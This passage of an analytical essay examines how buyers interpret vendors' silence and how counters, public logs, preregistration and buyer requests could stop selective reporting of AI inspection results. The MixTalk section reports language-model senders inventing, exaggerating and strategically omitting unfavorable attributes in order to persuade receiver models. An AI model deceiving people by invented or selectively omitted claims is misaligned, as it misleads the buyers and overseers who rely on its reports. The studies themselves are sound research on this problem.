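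Senders who expected receivers to interpret silence generously withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistakes came from the beliefs themselves. Many were not skeptical enough about what they had not been shown.

Jin and colleagues found this among receivers who did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what the sender withheld. Software buyers may not get that feedback, because a flaw in a component can take years to surface, and a buyer who rejects a component usually never learns whether it was sound.

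In several cheap-talk experiments reviewed by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers also put too much trust in claims they could not verify. Attestation would protect these receivers from invented reports, but not from senders who withhold reports.

### When some buyers take silence at face value

In the example with five scores, suppose that a share t of buyers infer nothing from silence and pay 3, the average score. The other buyers are skeptical and pay what silent vendors are worth on average. A vendor does not know which kind of buyer it faces.

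If only the vendor with a 1 stays silent, it receives 3 from a trusting buyer and 1 from a skeptical one, or 1 + 2t on average. The vendor with a 2 prefers to show its report if this average is below 2, which requires t to be below 1/2. If the vendors with a 1 and a 2 both stay silent, skeptical buyers pay 1.5, and a silent vendor receives 1.5 + 1.5t on average. This exceeds 2 when t is above 1/3, so the vendor with a 2 stays silent. When t is between 1/3 and 1/2, either pattern can persist.

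| Share of trusting buyers | Scores that stay silent | What silence brings | Average loss of a trusting buyer, per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

When most buyers are skeptical, most vendors show their reports to everybody, which also protects the few trusting buyers. That protection disappears if vendors can recognize trusting buyers and choose what to show each buyer. Vendors would then hide the 1s and 2s only from trusting buyers, who would lose 0.6 per purchase however few they were. Trusting buyers are therefore safer if vendors post their reports publicly.

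With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the vendor at the cut-off x is indifferent when x = t/2 + (1 − t)x/2, which gives

x = t / (1 + t)

With one trusting buyer in ten, vendors with scores below 0.09 stay silent. The cut-off follows the same formula as when some vendors have no report, with t in place of √(1 − p). One trusting buyer in ten has the same effect on disclosure as one vendor in a hundred without a report, so a small share of trusting buyers reduces disclosure less than an equally small share of vendors without reports. When nine vendors in ten have a report, adding one trusting buyer in five raises the cut-off from 0.24 to 0.30.

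Trusting silent vendors leads to different mistakes when the buyer can only adopt or reject. Suppose 70 per cent of components are sound, and every vendor is known to hold a perfectly accurate report. In every 1,000 components, 300 are flawed, and their vendors stay silent. A skeptical buyer rejects all 300, while a trusting buyer still believes each has a 70 per cent chance of being sound and adopts them all. If only 30 per cent of components are sound, the trusting buyer also rejects every flawed component, but because sound components are rare, not because the vendors were silent. An experiment can therefore identify naive receivers only if they would say yes after silence.

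### Evidence and commitment in one experiment

Fréchette and colleagues directly tested the distinction between evidence and commitment in a game very close to the vendor's. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver guesses its color and earns 2 dollars if the guess is right. The sender earns 2 dollars whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a sound component, and a guess of red corresponds to adoption. The prior probability of red is 1/3, compared with 0.3 for a sound component in the vendor's game.

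The sender first announces a rule stating how often it will send "red", "blue" or no message for each color of ball. It then sees the ball and can secretly change the part of the rule that applies to that color. The computer follows the announced rule with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, which is the sender's degree of commitment, and otherwise follows the revised one. In half of the treatments the sender can send any message, and in the other half it can only name the true color or send no message.

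The 384 subjects were undergraduates at New York University. Each kept one role for 25 rounds with changing partners and learned the full outcome after every round. Fréchette and colleagues analyzed the last ten rounds. They measured how much senders revealed as the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a perfect Bayesian receiver would make. The correlation is 0 if the sender reveals nothing useful and 1 if the sender reveals everything.

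| Degree of commitment | Provable messages: theory | Provable messages: observed | Unprovable messages: theory | Unprovable messages: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The first row is closest to hard evidence and cheap talk, since a degree of 0.2 is too low to matter in theory. With evidence, a sender who has seen a red ball will prove it unless the announced rule binds. Suppose the sender announces that it will stay silent about red balls, and this rule binds with probability ρ. Silence then comes from red balls with probability ρ/3 and from blue balls with probability at least (1 − ρ) × 2/3. A receiver who sees silence has reason to guess red only if the first probability is at least as large as the second, which requires ρ to be 2/3 or more. A vendor with attested reports would likewise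 gain nothing from a promise that bound it only half the time.

The directions in the table match the theory. More commitment led senders to reveal more when they could prove nothing and less when they could prove the truth. The secret revisions came especially close to the predictions. At a commitment of 0.8, senders without evidence had a score of 0.43 for their announced rules and 0.02 for their revised rules, because they nearly always claimed red once they knew the color. Senders with evidence had scores of 0.83 and 0.99.

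With full commitment, the theory predicts the same outcome whether or not messages are provable, but senders with provable messages revealed more than twice as much as senders without them. To reach the commitment payoff with provable messages, a sender has to stay silent about every red ball and prove half of the blue ones, so that after silence the receiver thinks red has a probability of exactly 1/2. Many senders didn't find this odd plan. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders acted as if their announcement did not bind them. These senders revealed everything if they had evidence and always claimed red if they did not. The experimenters found such senders among those whose announced and revised rules they could compare, and a statistical model that includes them reproduces a considerable part of the gap.

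In this experiment, provable messages were more useful to a buyer than sender commitment. Senders with provable messages and little commitment scored 0.90, while senders with full commitment but no provable messages (the Bayesian persuasion setting) scored 0.34. These scores exclude receivers' errors. Based on the guesses people actually made, the score under full commitment was 0.68 with provable messages and 0.22 without them.

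Receivers also relied less on an announced rule when it was less binding. When the rule always applied, they guessed red after silence more often if the rule made red likely, but when it applied only one time in five, it hardly affected their guesses. People who distrust a promise that the sender can secretly break are likely to distrust a vendor's unenforceable promise to publish everything.

The experiment is weaker evidence that they distrust silence itself. Blue balls are twice as common as red ones, so a receiver who learns nothing from silence guesses blue, just as a skeptical one does. Either kind of receiver would produce the near-complete disclosure in the first row. This, along with the feedback after every round, may partly explain why disclosure worked so much better here than for Jin and colleagues.

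### Restaurants and food labels

Fréchette and colleagues cite two field studies that document failures of unraveling, Mathios on nutrition labels for food and Jin and Leslie on restaurant hygiene grade cards. The restaurant's case is close to the vendor's because a grade card, like an attested report, comes from someone other than the seller and costs almost nothing to display. If diners treated a missing card as bad news, nearly every restaurant should display one.

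Field studies cannot easily show which condition for full disclosure failed, because trusting customers, doubt about whether a grade exists, and a cost of showing it all keep middling sellers quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* has the same problem. It estimates a large hidden disclosure cost in companies' earnings forecasts, using a model in which investors are fully skeptical. If some investors did not treat silence as bad news, companies would withhold more, and the extra silence would raise the model's estimate of the cost.

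### Language models as sender and receiver

When AI agents handle both sides of a purchase, the buyer's skepticism depends on its model and instructions. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies such exchanges with a game called MixTalk. A sender model knows 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which attributes to state and adds a short persuasive text. Its goal is for some of the receiver's estimates to be accurate and others to be high.

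The receiver model then estimates all the attributes, including those that the sender left out. It can check half of them with tools. For a used car, for example, it can check the ownership status but not whether the cabin is smell-free. The number of checks is limited, each carries a penalty for the receiver, and some are unreliable. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward. Each statement also carries a small penalty for the sender, so an omission can have an innocent explanation, as in the models of costly disclosure.

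Five models, all released in 2025, played both roles against each other, with 90 games for each pairing. These are the results for receivers in the games with 12 attributes:

| Receiver | Accuracy of its estimates | Cost of its checks | Payoff | Pessimism about omitted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
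| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.03 |

GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five that is not a reasoning model, did by far the worst because it paid for too many checks, not because senders fooled it more often. Its estimates were about as accurate as those of the others, and the payoffs are almost exactly accuracy minus the cost of checks.

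The last column is the most direct measure of how receivers treat silence. It shows how far below the prior average a receiver estimated the attributes the sender left out, weighted by their importance. A receiver that treats an omission as uninformative scores 0. All five receivers scored slightly above 0 in these games.

In the games with 24 attributes, senders left out much more. Measured by importance, Grok's omissions rose from 8 to 50 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 17 to 54 per cent. Pessimism did not rise with them: Kimi scored −0.01, Gemini 0.00 and GPT-4.1-mini −0.02, so on average these three filled the gaps as if the sender had left things out at random. Some pessimism was warranted, because omitting a good attribute saves the same money as omitting a bad one of equal cost, and the sender has more reason to omit the bad one. But assuming the worst about every gap would have been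 a mistake, because a sender might omit a good attribute to save money.

There is a little evidence that omission hurt senders. Gemini left out the most, 77 per cent in the larger games, and had the lowest average payoff as a sender. Mahmud and colleagues think its omissions made receivers more suspicious. But Gemini also judged the persuasive texts, and it rated its own about 1 out of 5 and every other sender's almost 4, so poor writing could account for much of the loss.

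Mahmud and colleagues then reran the game under cheap talk and under disclosure with only one pair of models, Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Under cheap talk, the sender could make statements without penalty and the receiver had no tools. Under disclosure, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender chose to state.

Grok invented and exaggerated far more under cheap talk than under disclosure. Under disclosure it largely stopped inventing and instead left out unfavorable attributes, as Milgrom's salesman would. Despite these omissions, the receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure, less accurate in the mixed game and least accurate under cheap talk.

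GPT-5-mini, the receiver, became more pessimistic about missing attributes as information became less credible. It was therefore least pessimistic under disclosure, where Grok, the sender, was choosing most carefully what to omit. This is the opposite of what theory predicts. Silence should arouse more suspicion in a disclosure game than under cheap talk, because a sender with good news can prove it. The result comes from a single pair of models, but of the pairs in these experiments, that one most closely resembles an AI vendor showing attested reports to an AI buyer.

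Mahmud and colleagues also gave one receiver, Grok, advice drawn from the best performances in the tournament. In the larger games this raised Grok's average payoff by 6.5 per cent, mainly because it spent less on checks. The advice covered which statements to check and how much to spend, and did not mention omissions.

A later study, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), includes larger models. It used transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Models acted as the court and received the evidence in three rounds, with either the most or the least incriminating items first. These models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and three open-weight models, the smallest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

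Without instructions on how to reason, the large models updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes's rule requires. On cases with independent pieces of evidence, their stated beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated ones, while smaller models' beliefs correlated less. But the court eventually saw every item, so the study measures how models weigh the evidence they have, not whether they notice missing evidence. A buyer's agent could weigh evidence well and still overlook a vendor's silence, as the MixTalk receivers often did. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, and they may interpret omissions differently.

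### Could an attestation lower the buyer's guard?

An attestation might make buyers less alert to what a vendor has left out, but this is conjecture because none of these experiments varied whether a report carried a badge or a proof of origin. A buyer who has just checked a signature has settled one doubt about the vendor and may feel that it has settled the others. GPT-5-mini's lower pessimism under disclosure fits this idea, but it is equally consistent with the model having fewer lies to account for.

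If the conjecture is right, attested reports could leave a buyer worse off than no reports at all. Suppose the pipeline errs 10 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of components are sound, and a vendor secretly runs the pipeline ten times and shows one pass. A buyer who takes the pass at face value believes the component is sound with probability 0.79 and adopts it. Out of 1,000 components, this buyer adopts nearly all 300 sound ones and about 456 flawed ones, so it decides rightly 54 per cent of the time. A buyer who dismissed every report as cheap talk would reject everything and be right 70 per cent of the time. The attestation does this harm only because it makes the pass believable to a buyer who does not ask how many runs came before it.

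A badge could also have the opposite effect. Once most vendors attach an attested report, buyers would more easily notice a listing without one, much as they might notice a missing hygiene grade on a street where every other restaurant displays its card. The badge would not help them notice a vendor that shows one pass and hides four fails, because its listing looks complete.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving receivers the same selected reports with and without a proof of origin, and asking what they think the sender has withheld. It would need a prior at which trusting and skeptical receivers act differently. It would also need a condition without feedback, since most buyers get little feedback.

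A buyer who uses an AI agent could try writing the skeptical rule into its prompt, for example by telling it to score a missing report as a 1. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow a belief-updating rule written as an equation in the prompt, while small models often could not. Reinforcement learning cut the small models' errors by 26.5 per cent on versions of the rules that they had not met in training. None of those rules dealt with missing evidence, however, and the agent would still need to know which reports ought to exist. People are harder to instruct than agents.

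## How a sender could prove that nothing was left out

A buyer can hold a missing report against the vendor only if the buyer knows that the report should exist. A completeness proof would let the buyer know this, because it is evidence that the reports shown are all the reports there are. A vendor that showed a passing report with such a proof could not also be withholding a failing one.

Proving that nothing was left out is harder than attesting one report. A run that the vendor deletes leaves nothing to sign, and the claim that no other runs happened covers every computer the vendor could have used. The vendor can prove this claim only against a list that it cannot shorten, because a missing item would then be noticeable.

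Guan's AEX, the signature scheme for AI services, lets a client check that a single answer is complete. The service sends a long answer in pieces and keeps a running fingerprint, which it updates by hashing the previous fingerprint together with each new piece and its position. The last piece carries a signature over the final fingerprint. If anyone removes, swaps or inserts a piece, the fingerprint no longer matches, and if the final signature is missing, the client knows that the answer stops early. AEX can also prove that a field was missing from a request. The client lists certain fields, and the signature covers which of them were missing, so nobody can fill one in on the way. Both proofs work because the set of pieces or fields is finite and fixed. A vendor's series of runs has no last item, because the vendor can always start another run after showing the series.

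### Numbering the runs

Suppose the sealed chip adds 1 to a counter at every run and signs the number along with the report. A vendor that shows report 3 has to account for reports 1 and 2. The buyer can check for a fourth by sending a fresh nonce, which the chip signs together with the counter's current value. If that value is 3 and the vendor shows all three reports, no run on that chip is missing.

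Suppose the counter reads 2 for the pipeline that errs 10 per cent of the time, and the vendor shows one pass. The buyer treats the other report as a fail, which cancels the pass and returns its belief that the component is sound to 0.3. The same pass raised the belief only to 0.69 when the buyer expected two runs but had no counter to confirm them. A vendor with two passes shows both and brings the belief to 0.97. Hiding a fail gains the vendor nothing, because the buyer can see how many runs took place, which is the condition for unraveling. With a current reading, the vendor also does not have to use up a known capacity with empty runs to show that it has hidden nothing.

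The chip has to assign each report its number before releasing it. Otherwise the vendor could read a fail and cut the power before the count went up. But then a genuine crash also uses up a number and leaves a gap that looks like a hidden fail. The chip also has to keep the count in memory that nobody can set back to an earlier value. If the count were on an ordinary disk, the vendor could restore an old copy and get the old count back.

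A cryptographic proof of inference has no such memory. Solberg has released his prover as open software, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor can make as many proofs as they like. Each proof depends only on its inputs, so it can't show whether it was the first or the fifth. A vendor that relies on proofs instead of chips therefore needs an outside count, kept by a log, a register or a buyer.

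Even with a good counter, the vendor can hide runs by buying more chips. If five chips each make one run, all five sign "run 1", and the vendor can show whichever one gave a pass. A pass is then worth 0.51, the same as after five hidden runs. The buyer can prevent this by naming the chip it will accept.

It is also unclear what the counter should count. If it keeps a separate count for each component, the vendor can change a comment in the code and start again at 1, since the edited file has a different fingerprint. If it counts everything, some of the missing numbers will belong to inspections for other customers. The vendor would have to disclose those reports to show that they did not cover edited copies of the same component.

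### Runs that no counter sees

A counter inside the pipeline counts only that program's runs. The vendor can preview the result without adding to the count, either on another machine or by running a closely related model that usually reaches the same verdict.

Suppose that each cosmetic edit to the file gives a new draw of the result, and that the vendor previews ten edited copies and gives the chip one that passes. The counter reads 1, the vendor shows report 1, and the completeness proof is valid. A buyer who relies on the proof puts the chance that the component is sound at 0.79, but the true figure is 0.40, the same as after ten secret runs. The buyer's estimate is too high because the counter includes only signed results and misses the others that the vendor has seen.

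Fresh randomness in the chip makes previews much less useful, and keeping the model secret prevents them. If only one service has the certified model's weights and also keeps the count, every preview is counted. The buyer then has to trust that service, and a close enough substitute for the model would still give the vendor a hint.

### A log that others can read

Other people can keep the record of reports instead of the chip. The chip sends a fingerprint of each report to a public log before it releases the report to the vendor, and buyers accept only reports that appear there. The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. Each entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it, much like the pieces of an answer in AEX, so deleting one would change every later fingerprint. The texts stay private, but any buyer can see how many reports the vendor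 has and when it made them. If all of the vendor's chips post under its name, using extra chips no longer helps it hide reports.

A log can also prove that a vendor has no report. In the example where nine vendors in ten held a score, those with scores below 0.24 hid among the vendors without a report. With a log, a vendor without a report can show its empty record, and the buyer pays it 0.5, the average. The buyer pays nothing to a vendor that refuses to open its entry, so every vendor with an entry shows its score.

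If vendors can preview their scores, the same problem arises before the logged run. A vendor that has privately seen a score of 0.1 never makes the logged run, and its empty record looks just like that of a vendor that could not use the pipeline at all. If nine vendors in ten can preview their exact score, the cut-off is 0.24 again, and the hidden scores are now on the vendors' own computers.

A vendor that keeps the log privately can keep two versions of it. Suppose it runs the pipeline five times and gets four fails followed by a pass. It can give the buyer a log showing only the pass and give an auditor a log showing all five runs. Both logs are internally consistent and have valid signatures, so the cheating goes undetected unless the buyer and the auditor compare copies. If they do, the two conflicting signed histories of the same log are hard evidence of cheating, which either of them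 can show to anyone.

Preventing a split requires everyone to see the same latest fingerprint. The vendor could publish it somewhere outside its control, or independent witnesses could sign it after checking that it extends the one they signed before. A counter also helps, because the pass in the buyer's log would be numbered 5, and a log whose only entry is numbered 5 is clearly missing earlier entries.

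### Registering the run before it happens

The vendor could instead file its plan with a public register before the run. The plan would contain the component's fingerprint, the pipeline, the prompt, the number of runs, and the date by which the vendor would post the results. Anyone could then see if a registered run had no posted result, and the vendor could not decide afterwards which prompt or pass mark counted. But the register would not show runs that the vendor never registered.

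Registration has to happen before the sender is likely to know the result. *Identification Design* (2025) notes that US law requires sponsors to register certain clinical trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to declare what they will measure. A drug company seldom knows three weeks into a trial how it will end, but in that time one graphics processor could make more than 19,000 of Solberg's proofs. The vendor of an AI pipeline therefore has to register the plan before the run, and someone else has to supply the date.

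Somebody also has to compare the plan with the report. *Identification Design* cites a systematic review of 3,140 randomized trials, which found discrepancies in the reported use of control variables in 46 to 82 per cent of the relevant trials. An attestation makes this comparison easy, because it only requires checking whether the fingerprints of the component, the prompt and the model match the registered ones.

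The vendor can still preview first and register afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the same problem in research, where a scientist can try one language model or prompt after another until the desired result appears. It proposes registering a test on models that have not yet been released. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then fixed their protocol on 25 March 2026. They also specified in advance that only new mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would count. The first to appear, Grok 4.20, supplied the confirmatory test, and five later models served as follow-ups.

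A vendor could likewise register its component for inspection by the next release of the certified model. The vendor could not see the result in advance, but it would have to wait for the release, and the buyer would at first have no measured error rate for the new model. The vendor might also be able to predict the verdict fairly well by running older versions, if the new one tends to miss the same flaws.

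### A request from the buyer

The buyer can also request the run. Once the vendor has published the component's fingerprint, the buyer chooses the pipeline and the prompt and sends a random number and a deadline. As long as that number fixes the pipeline's random draws, only one report can satisfy the request, so the buyer does not need to know how many other runs the vendor has made.

A deadline prevents a vendor from hiding a fail by saying that the inspection is still under way, because silence past the deadline counts as a refusal. An hour is ample time to repeat the computation with the same random number after a genuine crash. Similarly, an AEX client can mark the attestation as required, and a service that cannot supply one then has to return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The buyer still has to decide how to interpret the error. Receiver-private delivery would go further,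 since the vendor could not read the result before deciding whether to pass it on.

A vendor that knows of a flaw the pipeline always misses can still offer components with that flaw, and they will pass no matter what number the buyer sends. The buyer can make this harder by naming the pipeline only after the vendor has committed to a component, as long as the pipelines it chooses from miss different flaws.

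Separate requests also let the vendor try again with each new buyer. A marketplace could instead issue one request on behalf of all its buyers and publish the vendor's answer or its failure to answer.

### A duty to report everything

The law can also require the sender to report every result. Clinical trials are the best precedent because they combine a public register with a legal duty to report. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results on the register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of last measuring the main outcome. The duty covers both favorable and unfavorable results, whether or not the product reaches the market, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to levy fines of more than 10,000 dollars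 a day.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results were due by 16 September 2019:

| | Trials | Share of those due |
|---|---|---|
| Results due | 4,209 | 100% |
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted at any time | 2,686 | 63.8% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

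The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. The share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that the FDA had imposed any.

These figures do not show how much of the non-reporting was deliberate. Trials run by the US government had the lowest compliance of any group, 31.4 per cent. Sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials had almost 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those in the bottom quarter. Both findings suggest poor organization more than concealment. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. This could be because companies held back some bad results, though there may be other reasons.

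DeVito and colleagues could count the 1,523 missing results only because each of those trials had an entry in the register. They now publish a list of every overdue trial and its sponsor. Dai and colleagues point to a weaker case, the trials run after a drug's approval, which companies must also report but do not register in advance. Merck, for example, delayed releasing post-approval trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

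Enforcement has increased a little. In April 2026 the FDA announced that it had reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to post trial results, and complained that they often fail to disclose negative ones. By the agency's internal count, 29.6 per cent of covered trials have no posted results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. That is lower than the 36 per cent of 2019, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial. In October the agency sent formal letters to Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

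A duty like this also has a limited scope. The rule did not cover 294,817 of the 316,342 trials in the register in 2019. It leaves out early (Phase 1) drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) explains. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials with no results in the register more than 395 days after completion, and only four of them fell under the US duty. The count leaves out older trials, to which a US court extended the duty in 2020. If a law required vendors to report "final" inspections, they could call the first four runs development runs and the fifth one final.

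Trial results missing from a register may still have been reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64 per cent of them in advance and posted results in the register for 46 per cent, but within five years they had reported results for 81 per cent somewhere, often in a journal.

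If vendors had to report every run of the 90 per cent pipeline, a pass would persuade a software buyer only if at least two in three vendors obeyed. This assumes that vendors who obey run the pipeline once and the rest rerun it until it passes. If 63.8 per cent obey, which is the share of trials that ever reported, a pass raises the buyer's belief to only 0.49, and the buyer rejects the component. If 40.9 per cent obey, the belief is 0.39. Treating every vendor who disobeys as a cheat is harsher than the trial data justify, but a rerun costs far less than a second clinical trial.

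### Registers and logs for AI evaluations

People who test AI models have the same problem with their own results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to such studies, for example when a team runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Their system makes omissions from published reports easier to see, but it deliberately excludes plans and pilot runs, which rarely appear in published work, and refers these to separate registers.

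*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require registration, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried and treat unregistered results as exploratory. The question is a good one, but reviewers can't verify the answer unless something recorded the attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, call for safety tests to report results at a number of attempts fixed in advance. This makes the number of attempts part of the result, but readers still have to take that number on trust.

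*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proposes and follows a stricter routine, in which researchers register the rules of an evaluation before they run it, log every later change, and keep the negative results. The paper lists 147 changes and four faulty launches that its researchers stopped and redid. This record is unusually candid, but a reader could not detect a change that was left out of the log.

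Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers submit their experiment logs with each paper so that reviewers can check the claims against them. Reviewers would publish a verdict on the logs, and a paper without logs would be labelled "unavailable", so the omission would at least be visible. But the proposal covers only the runs behind the paper's claims, and researchers may leave out the logs of ablations, which test how much one part of a method contributes by removing it. A team that trained ten models could submit a complete and genuine log of only the best one. Hicsonmez and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers could forge result files. Attestation could prevent the forgery, but the team would still choose which runs to submit.

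### The devices compared

A vendor can combine these devices, for example by including the chip's run number in each log entry. The table describes each device separately.

| Device | Withholding it removes | Withholding it leaves | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the attested pipeline | Attested runs on that chip, up to its latest signed reading | Previews, equivalent pipelines, runs on other chips | Special hardware; a genuine crash looks like a hidden fail |
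| Public append-only log | Every logged run on any of the vendor's chips | Previews, equivalent pipelines; split versions if nobody compares copies | Competitors see how often and when it inspects |
| Registration before the run | Missing results of registered runs; later changes to the prompt or pass mark | Unregistered runs; previews made before registering | Reveals its plans early and cannot adjust them quietly |
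| Request from the buyer, with random number and deadline | The requested result; choosing the best of several runs | Flaws that the vendor knows the pipeline misses; results from other buyers' requests | A new run for each buyer, on the buyer's schedule |
| Legal duty to report everything | Runs that the vendor would expect an enforcer to discover | Runs outside the duty's scope, and runs nobody else knows about | Paperwork, exposure of trade secrets, possible fines |
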